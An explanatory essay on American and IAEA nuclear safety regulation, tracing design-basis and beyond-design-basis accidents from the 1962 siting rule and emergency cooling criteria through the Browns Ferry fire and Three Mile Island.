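# Design-Basis Accidents and Beyond-Design-Basis Events in Nuclear Safety Regulation

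## What a nuclear licence requires a plant to withstand

A design-basis accident is an accident that the designers of a nuclear plant assume will happen, so that they can build the plant to survive it. For licensing, the regulator names a set of these accidents in advance, such as the break of a large cooling pipe, and the applicant must show by calculation that its plant would come through each one without endangering the public. An event is "beyond design basis" if it could happen but the designers did not have to provide for it in this way, usually because it was judged too unlikely.

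In the United States the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in 1975 took over the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) work of licensing nuclear power, but not of promoting it. Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the AEC to build weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards, and that these three jobs proved incompatible. The Act also set up a two-step licensing procedure. A utility first submitted a safety analysis and received a construction permit. It received an operating licence only after the AEC had determined that the finished plant met the safety requirements.

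The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards but does not license power plants. One of its publications, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), is a guide for designers of new plants. According to its preface, IAEA standards bind the agency's own operations and any state operation it assists. Otherwise, states may use the standards as a reference for their own rules and decide how far to apply them to old plants. NRC and IAEA terms do not always match, and for an American plant the NRC's terms have legal force.

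### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. But the fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, are radioactive and keep releasing energy as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat. According to the US Department of Energy (DOE) handbook chapter *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, about 7 percent of the energy of an average fission is released some time after the atom splits, and control rods have no effect on that part.

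The same chapter puts decay heat at 5 to 6 percent of full thermal power at the moment of shutdown, falling below 1 percent after about an hour. Another DOE text, *Decay Heat*, gives roughly 7 percent at shutdown, and the American Nuclear Society says the fall below 1 percent takes a few hours. Some of this variation is physical, because a core that has run at full power for days holds more fission products than one that has run at lower power.

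A reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, a common size for a large plant, delivers about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Just after shutdown, its decay heat is 6 to 7 percent of full power, or 180 to 210 megawatts. Some hours later it is 1 percent, or 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 13 kilograms of water every second, or nearly 50 tonnes an hour. It then declines slowly, to about 0.4 percent (12 megawatts) after a day and about 0.2 percent (6 megawatts) after a week, which still boils off nearly 10 tonnes an hour. Operators cannot switch off decay heat, so they have to keep removing it, for weeks if necessary.

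Three barriers keep the fission products in, and the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017) lists them in the order in which escaping material would meet them:

1. The fuel cladding, the zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel pellets.
2. The reactor coolant system, meaning the reactor vessel and the pipework through which the cooling water flows.
3. The containment building, which has to hold whatever gets past the other two.

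The cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment all depend on cooling, so they are not independent barriers. If the water falls below the top of the fuel, the cladding overheats and fails. If the fuel then melts, it can break through the vessel and endanger the containment. *Considerations on the Application of the IAEA Safety Requirements* (IAEA staff, 2016) lists hydrogen detonation, steam explosions and molten fuel eroding the concrete floor among the events that could breach the containment.

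Cooling reactor fuel requires water around it and somewhere to release the heat, usually the sea, a river, a lake or the open air. Most operating plants also need power for the pumps, valves and instruments used in cooling. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, and coolant drains out faster than the normal systems can replace it. In a station blackout, the plant has no alternating current from either the grid or its emergency generators, and the operators have only batteries and perhaps a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam.

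### Defence in depth

Designers follow the principle of defence in depth, so that safety does not rely on any one pump, barrier or operator. The NRC's *Defense in depth* describes it as independent and redundant layers that compensate for human and mechanical failure. The phrase comes from the trench systems of the First World War. In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces its nuclear use to Hanford, the wartime plutonium site in Washington state, where engineers spoke of "lines of defense". Their final line was a shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the AEC, applied the phrase "defense in depth" to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

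The IAEA divides the concept into five levels. Level 1 is careful design and construction, which keeps faults rare. Level 2 is the control and protection equipment that catches a fault before it grows into an accident. At level 3 are the safety systems, such as emergency cooling pumps, which deal with design-basis accidents. Level 4 covers the equipment and procedures for accidents that defeat the safety systems, up to and including a melted core. At level 5 the plant has already released radioactive material, and what remains is emergency response, on the site and in the surrounding area. (Regulators disagree about where level 3 ends. Some put accidents with several equipment failures but no melting there, and others put them at level 4.)

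Within a level, designers mostly achieve reliability by duplicating components. The single-failure criterion requires a safety system to work even when any one of its components fails, so a plant that needs one emergency generator must have at least two. This helps only if the copies fail separately. If both generators are in the same basement, one flood can disable them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components. The NRC (2016) therefore pairs redundancy with independence in its account of defence in depth. Designers can put the copies in different buildings or use different kinds of machine for the same job.

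IAEA staff consider dependent failures, notably common-cause failures, the most plausible way for a plant to lose a safety function such as core cooling. The 2024 IAEA guide states that full independence between levels of defence may be hard to achieve. For example, the emergency generators supply power during an ordinary loss of grid power at level 2 and also run the safety systems in an accident at level 3, so losing them weakens both levels.

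### Accidents, hazards and design values

Several of the terms below sound alike but refer to different kinds of thing. The US definitions are those in force in July 2026, although rules the NRC proposed that year would introduce new ones.

The *design basis* of a piece of equipment consists of the functions it must perform and the values its designers chose as "reference bounds for design", according to *Definitions* in the US Code of Federal Regulations. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, includes the example of an emergency diesel generator. The generator's function is to power essential equipment when the grid fails. Its values include a minimum output in kilowatts, enough stored fuel for a set number of days, and a maximum time in seconds to start and accept load.

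The design basis does not include every number on a plant's drawings. The pressure a containment can hold is part of its design basis because the safety analysis relies on the containment to hold pressure. In NEI's reading, the pressure rating of the pipes in a backup water system is not, because the analysis relies on that system to deliver water. If the pipes fall short of their rating but still deliver enough water, the system remains within its design basis.

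A *design-basis accident* is a sequence of events inside the plant that starts with an initiating event, such as a pipe break, and continues through the response of the plant's systems. The NRC's *Design-basis accident* defines it as a postulated accident that the facility "must be designed and built to withstand" without losing what it needs to protect the public. "Postulated" means that analysts assume the accident for the test, whether or not they expect it to happen.

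*Design-basis event* is a broader term than *design-basis accident*. The NRC's definitions don't define it, but they use it to define safety-related equipment, which a plant relies on to keep working during and after such events. NEI lists the conditions under which this equipment may have to work, which gives a fair idea of the term's scope: design-basis accidents, milder disturbances that any plant should expect in its lifetime, and external events and natural phenomena such as earthquakes. An earthquake can therefore be a design-basis event, but it is not a design-basis accident.

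Designers need to know how large an earthquake or flood a plant must withstand. A newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations requires safety-related equipment to withstand natural and man-made hazards "up to the design-basis external hazard levels". Such a level is a height of water for a flood and a strength of shaking for an earthquake. It does not specify a sequence of equipment failures, such as which pump fails next.

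Anything outside this is *beyond design basis*. The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies the term to accident sequences that it calls "possible" but "not fully considered" in the design because they were judged too unlikely. The NRC adds that analysts still study such sequences to learn what a design can withstand. The related term beyond-design-basis *events* includes floods and earthquakes above the design level.

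The IAEA also uses the term *design extension condition* for accidents that are outside the design-basis set but that designers must still take into account. These include accidents without serious fuel damage and accidents in which the core melts. The term does not cover everything beyond the design basis. In the Canadian regulator's scheme, which Liu (2025) reproduces in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, design extension conditions are one part of the beyond-design-basis accidents, and the rest lie outside the extended design. A plant may now contain equipment designed for accidents beyond the design basis, so IAEA staff found the phrase "the design basis of the plant" potentially misleading. They used "plant design envelope" to mean everything the designers had considered.

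### Three cases

The classic design-basis accident is a break in a large cooling pipe, which is very rare. As a rough guide, IAEA staff put the frequency of design-basis accidents between one in a hundred and one in a million per year. They note that large pipe breaks may be rarer than that and stay in the category by tradition.

Suppose a plant is designed for a six-metre flood and the water reaches seven metres. The flood is beyond design basis because of its size, but it may cause no accident if the doors hold or the important equipment sits higher up. Or the extra metre may reach the electrical switchgear and disable all the emergency generators at once, much as the 2011 tsunami did to most of those at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, in which a small increase in the hazard makes the outcome abruptly much worse. In IAEA usage the flood itself is not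 a design extension condition, though the accident it causes may be. Some member states include extreme hazards in their lists of such conditions anyway.

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current, from both the grid and the emergency generators. Designers plan for the loss of the grid by providing the generators. A blackout means the generators have failed too, so it lies beyond the traditional design-basis accidents, and the Code of Federal Regulations labels the safe shutdown that must follow it "non-design basis accident". Yet a separate NRC rule requires plants to cope with a blackout, and the IAEA lists it as a design extension condition. The American definition assumes that the batteries still work, so a plant that loses them as well is in a worse state than the blackout the NRC defined.

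A pipe break that may happen less than once in a million years is inside the design basis, while a blackout is outside it, even though IAEA staff say that some design extension conditions are about as frequent as some design-basis accidents. Regulators relied heavily on likelihood, tradition and engineering judgement when deciding where to draw the line. "Beyond design basis" means beyond what the licence required the designers to prove the plant could withstand, and a flood can still rise above that level.

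Safety-related equipment, which the plant relies on in design-basis events, must meet the strictest requirements. Under the IAEA guide, equipment for design extension conditions may belong to a lower safety class and need not meet the single-failure criterion. Analysts must make conservative assumptions about a design-basis accident, but for a design extension condition they may use a best estimate, their most realistic calculation of what the plant would do.

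## The postulated accident: how regulators drew up the list

The American list of design-basis accidents grew out of a single imagined accident, which the AEC used in the 1950s to decide how far a reactor should be from where people lived. Before then, distance was the main protection for the public. In 1948 the commission's safety advisers devised a rule of thumb that set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of its thermal power in kilowatts. By that rule a 10-megawatt reactor needed one mile. A plant delivering 1,000 megawatts of electricity would have needed about seventeen, too far for utilities that wanted to build near the cities they supplied.

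General Electric's engineers showed a way around this in the early 1950s, when they put a steel shell around a naval reactor at West Milton, New York. A reactor in a gastight building could stand closer to people, provided the building held whatever the reactor released in an accident. The AEC's reviewers then had to decide which accident the building should be able to contain, with very little operating experience to guide them. The reviewers judged applications case by case, according to Walker and Wellock, because the technology was too new for general standards. C. Rogers McCullough chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts. He told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

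### The maximum credible accident

Each applicant described the worst accident it found believable, which reviewers called the maximum credible accident, and calculated the resulting radiation dose to people nearby. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) defines it as an accident whose potential hazard is at least as great as that of any other accident "considered credible during the lifetime of the facility." For a water-cooled reactor, applicants usually assumed that a major pipe broke completely, the coolant flashed to steam, the fuel melted, and some of the fission products escaped into the reactor building.

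Regulators could call an accident "credible" without considering it likely or assigning it a numerical probability. DiNunno and colleagues call the complete shear of a pipe "an extremely unlikely event" but still base their credible accident on it. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957) calculated the effects of the worst possible accident at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts and judged such a catastrophe extremely unlikely. Some of the experts consulted for the study refused to put a figure on that judgement because they thought any figure would be meaningless.

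In practice, an accident counted as credible if experienced engineers were unwilling to rule it out. Their judgment depended on the design, since a safeguard they trusted could make an accident not credible. It also depended on past accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, NRC staff wrote that accidents of that type "must now be considered credible".

With no agreed standard, applicants reached very different answers. In 1958, the applicant for a small plant at Elk River, Minnesota, calculated that a person standing at the edge of the site for eight hours would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid. The rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm. The thyroid matters because it collects iodine, and radioactive iodine is one of the main products of fission. The AEC's reviewers thought the figure much too high to accept as a standard, but they approved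 the site with conditions. *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), a petition to change the dose limits, quotes a 1959 AEC report that attributed the spread mostly to differences in engineering judgement and only partly to differences between the plants. Applicants were asking the AEC to state its requirements.

### The 1962 siting rule

The AEC's advisers did not want it to set official figures. In *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards disclosed that it checked applications against a "generalized accident" of its own. It called this accident "an arbitrary artifact" and the reasoning behind it "admittedly loose". The committee used it because members could not convince themselves that a reactor could never lose its coolant. The members feared that official figures would create a false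 sense of certainty and stop applicants from proposing better methods. They also thought an owner who had met a federal number would become less alert to problems that appeared later.

The AEC went ahead, though it moved the sample calculation out of the rule after many commenters objected that it looked inflexible. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962) required an applicant to assume a large release of fission products inside the building and then work out three distances:

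- The *exclusion area*, which the owner controls, had to be large enough that a person at its boundary for the first two hours would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- The *low population zone* around it had to be large enough that a person at its outer edge would stay within the same two limits for the whole time the radioactive cloud took to pass.
- The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as that outer edge.

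The 25 rem figure matched a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. According to a footnote in the rule, both the 25 rem and 300 rem figures were reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable emergency doses for the public. Parillo found no comparable source for the 300 rem figure and calls it "somewhat arbitrary", since the radiation standards of the time would have led to about 150 rem.

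DiNunno and colleagues published the calculation separately, in a document usually known as TID-14844. They assumed that all of the noble gases, half of the halogens (the chemical group that includes iodine) and 1 percent of the solids escaped from the core into the building. These were the committee's own "arbitrary" fractions. In a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts, the core holds about 75 million curies of iodine-131 (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). Half of that reaches the building, where half of it sticks to surfaces, leaving about 19 million curies in the air. The building leaks 0.1 percent of its air a day, or one part in 12,000 in two hours. About 1,600 curies therefore get out in the first two hours, roughly one part in 48,000 of what the core contained. The analyst then assumes that a steady, light wind carries all of it straight towards one person.

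Most of these assumptions exaggerate the dose. DiNunno and colleagues estimated that shifts in the wind could cut it by a factor of 2 to 50 if the leak lasted for days. They also estimated that the weather at most sites would be more favourable than assumed about three-quarters of the time, lowering the dose by a factor of 5 to 1,000. Their calculation left out the effect of sprays and filters, which could have reduced the iodine by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

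But they also listed ways in which a real accident could be worse. The total release into the building could in theory be six times what they assumed, and the release of long-lived fission products 99 times. If the building failed at the outset, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude". In the iodine example, an intact building limits the escape to one part in 12,000 of the airborne material. The result therefore depended on the containment surviving a melted core, however cautious the analyst was about wind and weather.

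### Larger reactors and the emergency cooling problem

That assumption lasted about five years. Utilities began ordering much larger reactors in the mid-1960s. Walker and Wellock count 38 construction permits between 1963 and 1969 for units larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Larger cores produce more decay heat, and the manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards began to worry that a molten core in one of these plants could breach the containment.

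At the committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force in 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its October 1967 report said that a meltdown was improbable and that emergency cooling designs were reliable, but acknowledged that the containment might fail if emergency cooling failed after a loss of coolant. Walker and Wellock regard this as a milestone, because the AEC had until then treated the containment as a final and independent line of defence. The 1962 rule had assumed an accident in which the core melted but the containment stayed intact. Nobody could now guarantee that outcome for a large reactor, so designers had to prove that the emergency core cooling system would keep the core from melting.

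Regulators had little evidence that emergency cooling would work. The Atomic Energy Commission had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s to study loss-of-coolant accidents, but it kept diverting the project's money to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for the Idaho reactor ran small "semiscale" tests. They heated a simulated core 9 inches long (a real one is 144 inches), let the water escape, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without touching the core.

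The test rig differed from a power reactor in size, design and flow channels, so the result did not show that real systems would fail. But the analysts' methods had not predicted the result, and those methods were the main evidence that real systems would work. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet while it prepared a response. In June 1971 it issued interim acceptance criteria for emergency cooling, which in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate and forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the AEC, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the doubts.

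The AEC then held public hearings to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The resulting rule, section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46), appeared in January 1974. Walker and Wellock describe its changes to the interim criteria as small but important. One lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel cladding from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

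### The General Design Criteria and the single failure

While the dispute over cooling was developing, the AEC wrote down what every water-cooled plant must be able to do. In February 1971 it published 55 General Design Criteria in six groups: overall requirements, the barriers around the fission products, protection and reactivity control, fluid systems, containment, and the control of fuel and radioactivity.

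The criteria mostly list functions and name only a few accidents. Criterion 17 requires power supplies on the site and from the grid, each sufficient without the other. Criterion 35 requires emergency cooling that can prevent fuel damage severe enough to obstruct further cooling. Criterion 19 limits the dose in the control room during an accident to 5 rem, so that operators can stay at work. Criterion 2 covers natural hazards. Criterion 28 is unusual in naming specific events, including the ejection of a control rod from the core. The AEC also defined the largest loss-of-coolant accident as a break equivalent to the complete rupture of the largest pipe in the coolant system, with water pouring from both ends.

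The single-failure criterion applies to every accident in the set. The AEC defined a single failure as one occurrence that stops a component from doing its safety job, together with any failures that result from it. If two emergency diesel generators each power their own set of cooling pumps, one set has to be enough, because the designer must assume that one generator fails to start, but need not assume that both do. Neither the pipe break that starts the accident nor the loss of grid power counts as the single failure, since the analyst assumes them separately.

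The criterion made redundancy easy to check, because a reviewer could go through a diagram part by part and ask what would happen if each one failed. The AEC knew that this method missed common-cause failures. In the introduction to the criteria, it listed the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant parts in reactor shutdown systems among the matters for which it had not yet settled detailed requirements.

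### How an analyst works through a large pipe break

The rule of 1974 turned the pipe break into a calculation with a pass mark. For a pressurised water reactor, the commonest type, the analyst begins with a set of deliberately unfavourable assumptions:

1. The largest cooling pipe breaks completely. The analyst also tries smaller breaks and other locations, in case one of them gives a worse result.
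2. The grid fails, so the pumps must wait for the diesel generators to start.
3. The worst single component fails, often one of those generators.
4. Only safety-related equipment works. Ordinary pumps that might well be running get no credit.
5. The reactor has been running at 102 percent of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring it. Decay heat is 20 percent above the standard curve, so where the curve gives 100 megawatts the analyst must use 120.

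A computer model then simulates the accident. The water starts at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. When the pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and most of the water leaves as steam within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops because it needs the water to slow its neutrons, but the fuel is still hot and the cladding heats up quickly. As the pressure falls, compressed nitrogen pushes water from tanks into the system, which requires no power.

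At first, much of the injected water may flow out through the break, as it did in the semiscale tests. The rule therefore requires the analyst to subtract the water injected during this period from the amount in the vessel. Once the rush of escaping steam dies down, water refills the bottom of the vessel while the fuel above stays almost dry and keeps heating up. By then the pumps should be running on diesel power. As water rises into the core, steam carries heat away from the fuel above it, and within minutes the cladding temperature peaks and falls.

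The analyst compares the result with three numerical limits:

- The hottest cladding must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1 percent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

All three concern the reaction between hot zirconium and steam, which produces zirconium oxide, hydrogen and heat. At high enough temperatures, the reaction's own heat speeds it up. Oxidised cladding is brittle and could shatter when the cold water reaches it, dropping fuel pellets into a heap that water might not be able to cool. The hydrogen can burn or explode in the containment. Besides meeting the numerical limits, the applicant has to show that the core keeps a shape that water can cool, and that cooling can continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

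A plant passes if the model gives a peak of 2,150°F, but at 2,230°F the owner must improve the cooling, limit the power of the hottest fuel rods, or justify a better model. Since 1988 the NRC has also accepted realistic models, provided the applicant quantifies the uncertainty and shows a high probability of staying within the limits.

Analysts make other calculations for the same break, and an assumption that is cautious in one can be lenient in another. High pressure in the containment helps water re-enter the core, so the cooling analysis assumes low pressure, while the analysis of the building's strength assumes high pressure. To calculate the dose to the public, analysts still assume a large release from badly damaged fuel, even though the cooling analysis has shown that the fuel survives. This is the 1962 accident, kept as a test of the containment. The rule the NRC proposed in 2026,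 *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would also keep it and would still give credit only to safety-related features.

### The list in Chapter 15

The pipe break is the most demanding accident on a longer list. NRC staff review applications using the Standard Review Plan, a manual first issued in 1975. Its Chapter 15 sorts accidents and milder disturbances by how they first affect the reactor.

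| Event family | Example | Immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| The steam system removes too much heat | A main steam pipe breaks | Colder water speeds up the chain reaction |
| The steam system removes too little heat | The supply of water to the steam generators stops | Coolant temperature and pressure rise |
| Coolant flow through the reactor falls | A main coolant pump seizes | Fuel overheats |
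| Reactivity or the distribution of power changes | The core ejects a control rod | Power surges in part of the core |
| The amount of coolant increases | Emergency pumps start by mistake | The system overfills and its pressure rises |
| The amount of coolant decreases | A pipe breaks or a relief valve sticks open | Water no longer covers the fuel |
| Some other part of the plant releases radioactivity | A crane drops used fuel | Radioactive gas escapes with no fault in the reactor |
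| The control rods fail to insert after a disturbance | The turbine stops and the reactor does not shut down | Power stays high while cooling falls |

Failure of the control rods to insert has its own rule and is not a design-basis accident in the strict sense. For the other families, the limits depend on how often the NRC expects an event to occur. A disturbance expected during a plant's lifetime must not damage the fuel, while a rare accident may damage some of it as long as the core stays coolable and radiation doses stay within their limits.

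Besides guiding reviewers, Chapter 15 traditionally supplied the events that determined which equipment in a plant counted as safety-related, according to the NRC. The agency adds that this list of events worked well for large water-cooled reactors but can fit other designs poorly.

### The case for a fixed list

The strongest practical reason for a list was that nobody had the statistics for anything else. In 1965 a contractor reviewed about 1,500 reactor-years of American operation for the AEC and could conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. If an event has not happened in *N* reactor-years, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 divided by *N*, which gives 1 in 500 for 1,500 reactor-years. With a hundred reactors, that limit would allow an average of one catastrophe every five years. The experts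 believed the true figure was far lower, but operating records could not show it. A pipe-break calculation needs no such record, because the analyst assumes that the pipe breaks.

A list also makes the requirements clear. A designer knows the tests in advance, a reviewer can repeat the calculation, and an owner whose plant exceeds a limit has plainly broken a rule. This mattered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose licensing and inspection work, according to Walker and Wellock, grew about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970 while its regulatory staff grew by half. Industry had wanted something similar for years. In the Commission's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961), a collection of replies to the draft siting rule, the New York utility Consolidated Edison called the attempt to set limits for a maximum credible accident the draft's "major positive feature".

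Other replies were warier. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum predicted that the figures would become fixed in the minds of the public and the authorities, and that revising them would be very difficult. It was largely right. The AEC called its 1962 rule an "interim guide", yet in 2019 Parillo, an NRC engineer acting as a private individual, was still petitioning to replace the 25 rem figure, after trying for more than ten years to raise the matter inside the agency. By then the NRC had merged the separate thyroid limit into a single whole-body measure for new plants, which according to Parillo allows a higher thyroid dose than the old rule did.

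None of this shows that a plant which passes is safe. For that, the list has to support an argument with four premises:

1. Accidents fall into a manageable number of types.
2. The worst accident of each type is at least as demanding as all the others of that type.
3. A plant that survives the worst case will survive the milder ones.
4. Whatever the list excludes is too unlikely to matter.

If all four hold, a few dozen calculations cover an unlimited number of possible accidents.

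Physics supports the claim that accidents fall into types. Fuel overheats because it produces too much heat or loses too little, and there are a limited number of ways to upset that balance. But the families in Chapter 15 classify accidents by how they begin. What happens next depends on which equipment fails and what the operators do, and those combinations are far more numerous. A classification made for one kind of reactor may also miss the hazards of another. Oak Ridge National Laboratory complained in 1961 that the draft siting rule assumed a water-cooled reactor in a pressure-tight building and ignored accidents in nearby fuel stores and waste facilities.

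An engineer needs a single scale of severity to call one accident the worst of its type, and often there isn't one. A large break empties the reactor fastest, but a small break leaves the pressure too high for the low-pressure pumps used in a large break to force water in, so the plant depends on different equipment. Analysts therefore test a range of breaks, which helps as long as they think of the right ones. In 1961, lawyers at the University of Michigan's Atomic Energy Research Project doubted that anyone could identify a "maximum believable accident" precisely. They thought that, at least for engineering test reactors, less serious but more likely accidents might matter more to the choice of site.

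A plant that can survive the worst accident will also survive milder ones only if it responds to them in the same way. In a large pipe break, automatic systems do nearly everything in the first minutes, before an operator could usefully intervene. A small leak can go on for hours, and operators who misread it may turn off pumps that the safety analysis relied on, as they did at Three Mile Island.

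The exclusions are the hardest part to defend, because the engineers who made them had no way of measuring what they left out. Each excluded sequence may be very rare, but there may be many of them. A thousand sequences, each with a yearly chance of one in a million, add up to a yearly chance of one in a thousand. The judgement that two safety systems will not fail together usually assumes that they fail independently, which the AEC listed as an open question in 1971. WASH-1400, the first large attempt to count the excluded sequences, came out in 1975.

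By then F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, had proposed doing without the list. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Farmer was dissatisfied in 1967 with how arbitrary regulation by design-basis accidents was. He wanted analysts to estimate the probability and consequences of each event in a whole spectrum. He drew a curve on a graph of probability against the release of radioactive iodine, in place of a line between credible and incredible accidents. The larger a release would be, the rarer the designer had to make it.

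## Accidents inside the plant that the list left out

American regulators kept the list instead of adopting Farmer's curve, and when experience exposed a gap, they usually wrote a separate rule for it. Between 1975 and 1988 the NRC did this for cable fires, small leaks, failed shutdowns and station blackouts. "Beyond design basis" had meant whatever designers could leave out, but by 1988 some of the events it covered had their own requirements.

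### The Browns Ferry fire

Before 1975, the main federal rule on fire was General Design Criterion 3, which required designers to minimise the probability and effects of fires and to use noncombustible materials "wherever practical". The NRC says its early fire rules relied heavily on requirements for large non-nuclear industrial sites. Unlike those sites, a reactor produces decay heat that must be removed even during a fire.

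The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had redundant cooling systems, but many of their cables ran through the same room below the control room. In March 1975, workers had opened a seal in the wall of this room to install more cables. *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, a bulletin the NRC sent out weeks later, reports that the plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on one side of the wall, so air flowed through any gap. A technician looked for leaks by holding up a candle and watching the flame. The flame ignited the polyurethane foam in the temporary seal, and the fire spread along the cables for more than seven hours.

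Walker and Wellock write that the fire "nearly disabled" the safety equipment of one reactor. In *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2016) goes further and says that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. Both accounts can be true because emergency cooling is only part of a plant's safety equipment. Unit 1's operators kept its core covered by lowering the reactor pressure and pumping in water with ordinary pumps, which a design-basis analysis would have ignored.

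Applying the single-failure criterion should have revealed this problem. On a literal reading, a fire that burned through both sets of cables was one failure, and the plant had to survive it. In practice, reviewers worked from wiring diagrams, which show what each cable connects but not necessarily that two cables lie in the same tray.

Redundancy also matters more in some systems than in others, but the criterion requires the same redundancy in both. In risk calculations that the NRC's advisers cited in 2005, removing redundancy greatly increased the estimated frequency of core damage for some systems and barely changed it for others.

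*Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, by the NRC's review group (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), pointed out that the AEC had issued the construction permit in 1966, when much of what now seemed evident had not been evident. This is fair about the candle and the foam, but less convincing about the general problem of redundant equipment failing simultaneously, which the AEC had listed as an open question in 1971.

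New fire rules, section 50.48 of the federal code and its Appendix R, followed in November 1980. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* traces them directly to the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* explains that owners now had to assume a fire in each area of the plant and show that at least one system able to cool the core would survive. They could separate redundant cables by 20 feet of clear space, with fire detection and suppression, or put fire barriers between them. The rule applied regardless of how a fire began. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International puts the direct loss at Browns Ferry at about $10 million and the indirect loss, mostly from 18 months without the plant's electricity, at $300–500 million in 1976 dollars.

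### Three Mile Island and the small leak

The accident at Three Mile Island began with an event already on the list. The guidance for reviewers included a stuck-open relief valve, and analysts had to calculate a range of pipe breaks, large and small. But the large break got most of the attention. Walker and Wellock say regulators and the industry had assumed that a large break was the most likely cause of a loss-of-coolant accident.

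At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 was running at 97 percent power when a pump in the system that returns water to the steam generators stopped, and the main feedwater pumps then shut down too, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve stuck open when it should have closed, but a light in the control room showed only that it had received the signal to close.

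The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. As water escaped and pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into this tank. The gauge on the tank therefore read high while the reactor was losing coolant, and no gauge showed the level in the reactor vessel. The operators had been trained not to let the pressuriser fill completely. When the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as designed, they cut the pumps' flow to a trickle. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

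The case for a fixed list depended on the worst accident of each type covering the milder ones. This held for pumping capacity, since the plant had enough emergency cooling to replace the water leaving through the valve. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the event would have been minor if the crew had left the pumps running. But an analysis of the large break, however pessimistic its assumptions about heat and flow, could not show whether people would recognise a slow leak when their instruments misled them.

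The damage also exceeded the limits used in the pipe-break calculation. Nearly half the cladding reacted with steam, against a limit of 1 percent. The hydrogen this produced burned inside the containment about ten hours into the accident, but the containment held. Of the 66 million curies of iodine-131 in the core, fewer than 20 escaped, according to Walker and Wellock. The 1962 method would have predicted about 1,400 curies in the first two hours. The old assumption of a large release inside a sound building was very cautious for this accident, although according to the cooling analysis no such release would occur.

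The NRC sent plants nine bulletins between April and July 1979, as its *Task II.K* records, and revised emergency procedures and operator training for small leaks. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979) then proposed 23 requirements, including a direct indication of whether a relief valve was open, instruments to warn of inadequate core cooling, and a technical adviser on each shift. It also found that plants might be using high-pressure emergency cooling more often than the system's designers had expected. It recommended emergency power for the pressuriser's heaters and relief valves, so that a loss of grid power would not force operators to use that system.

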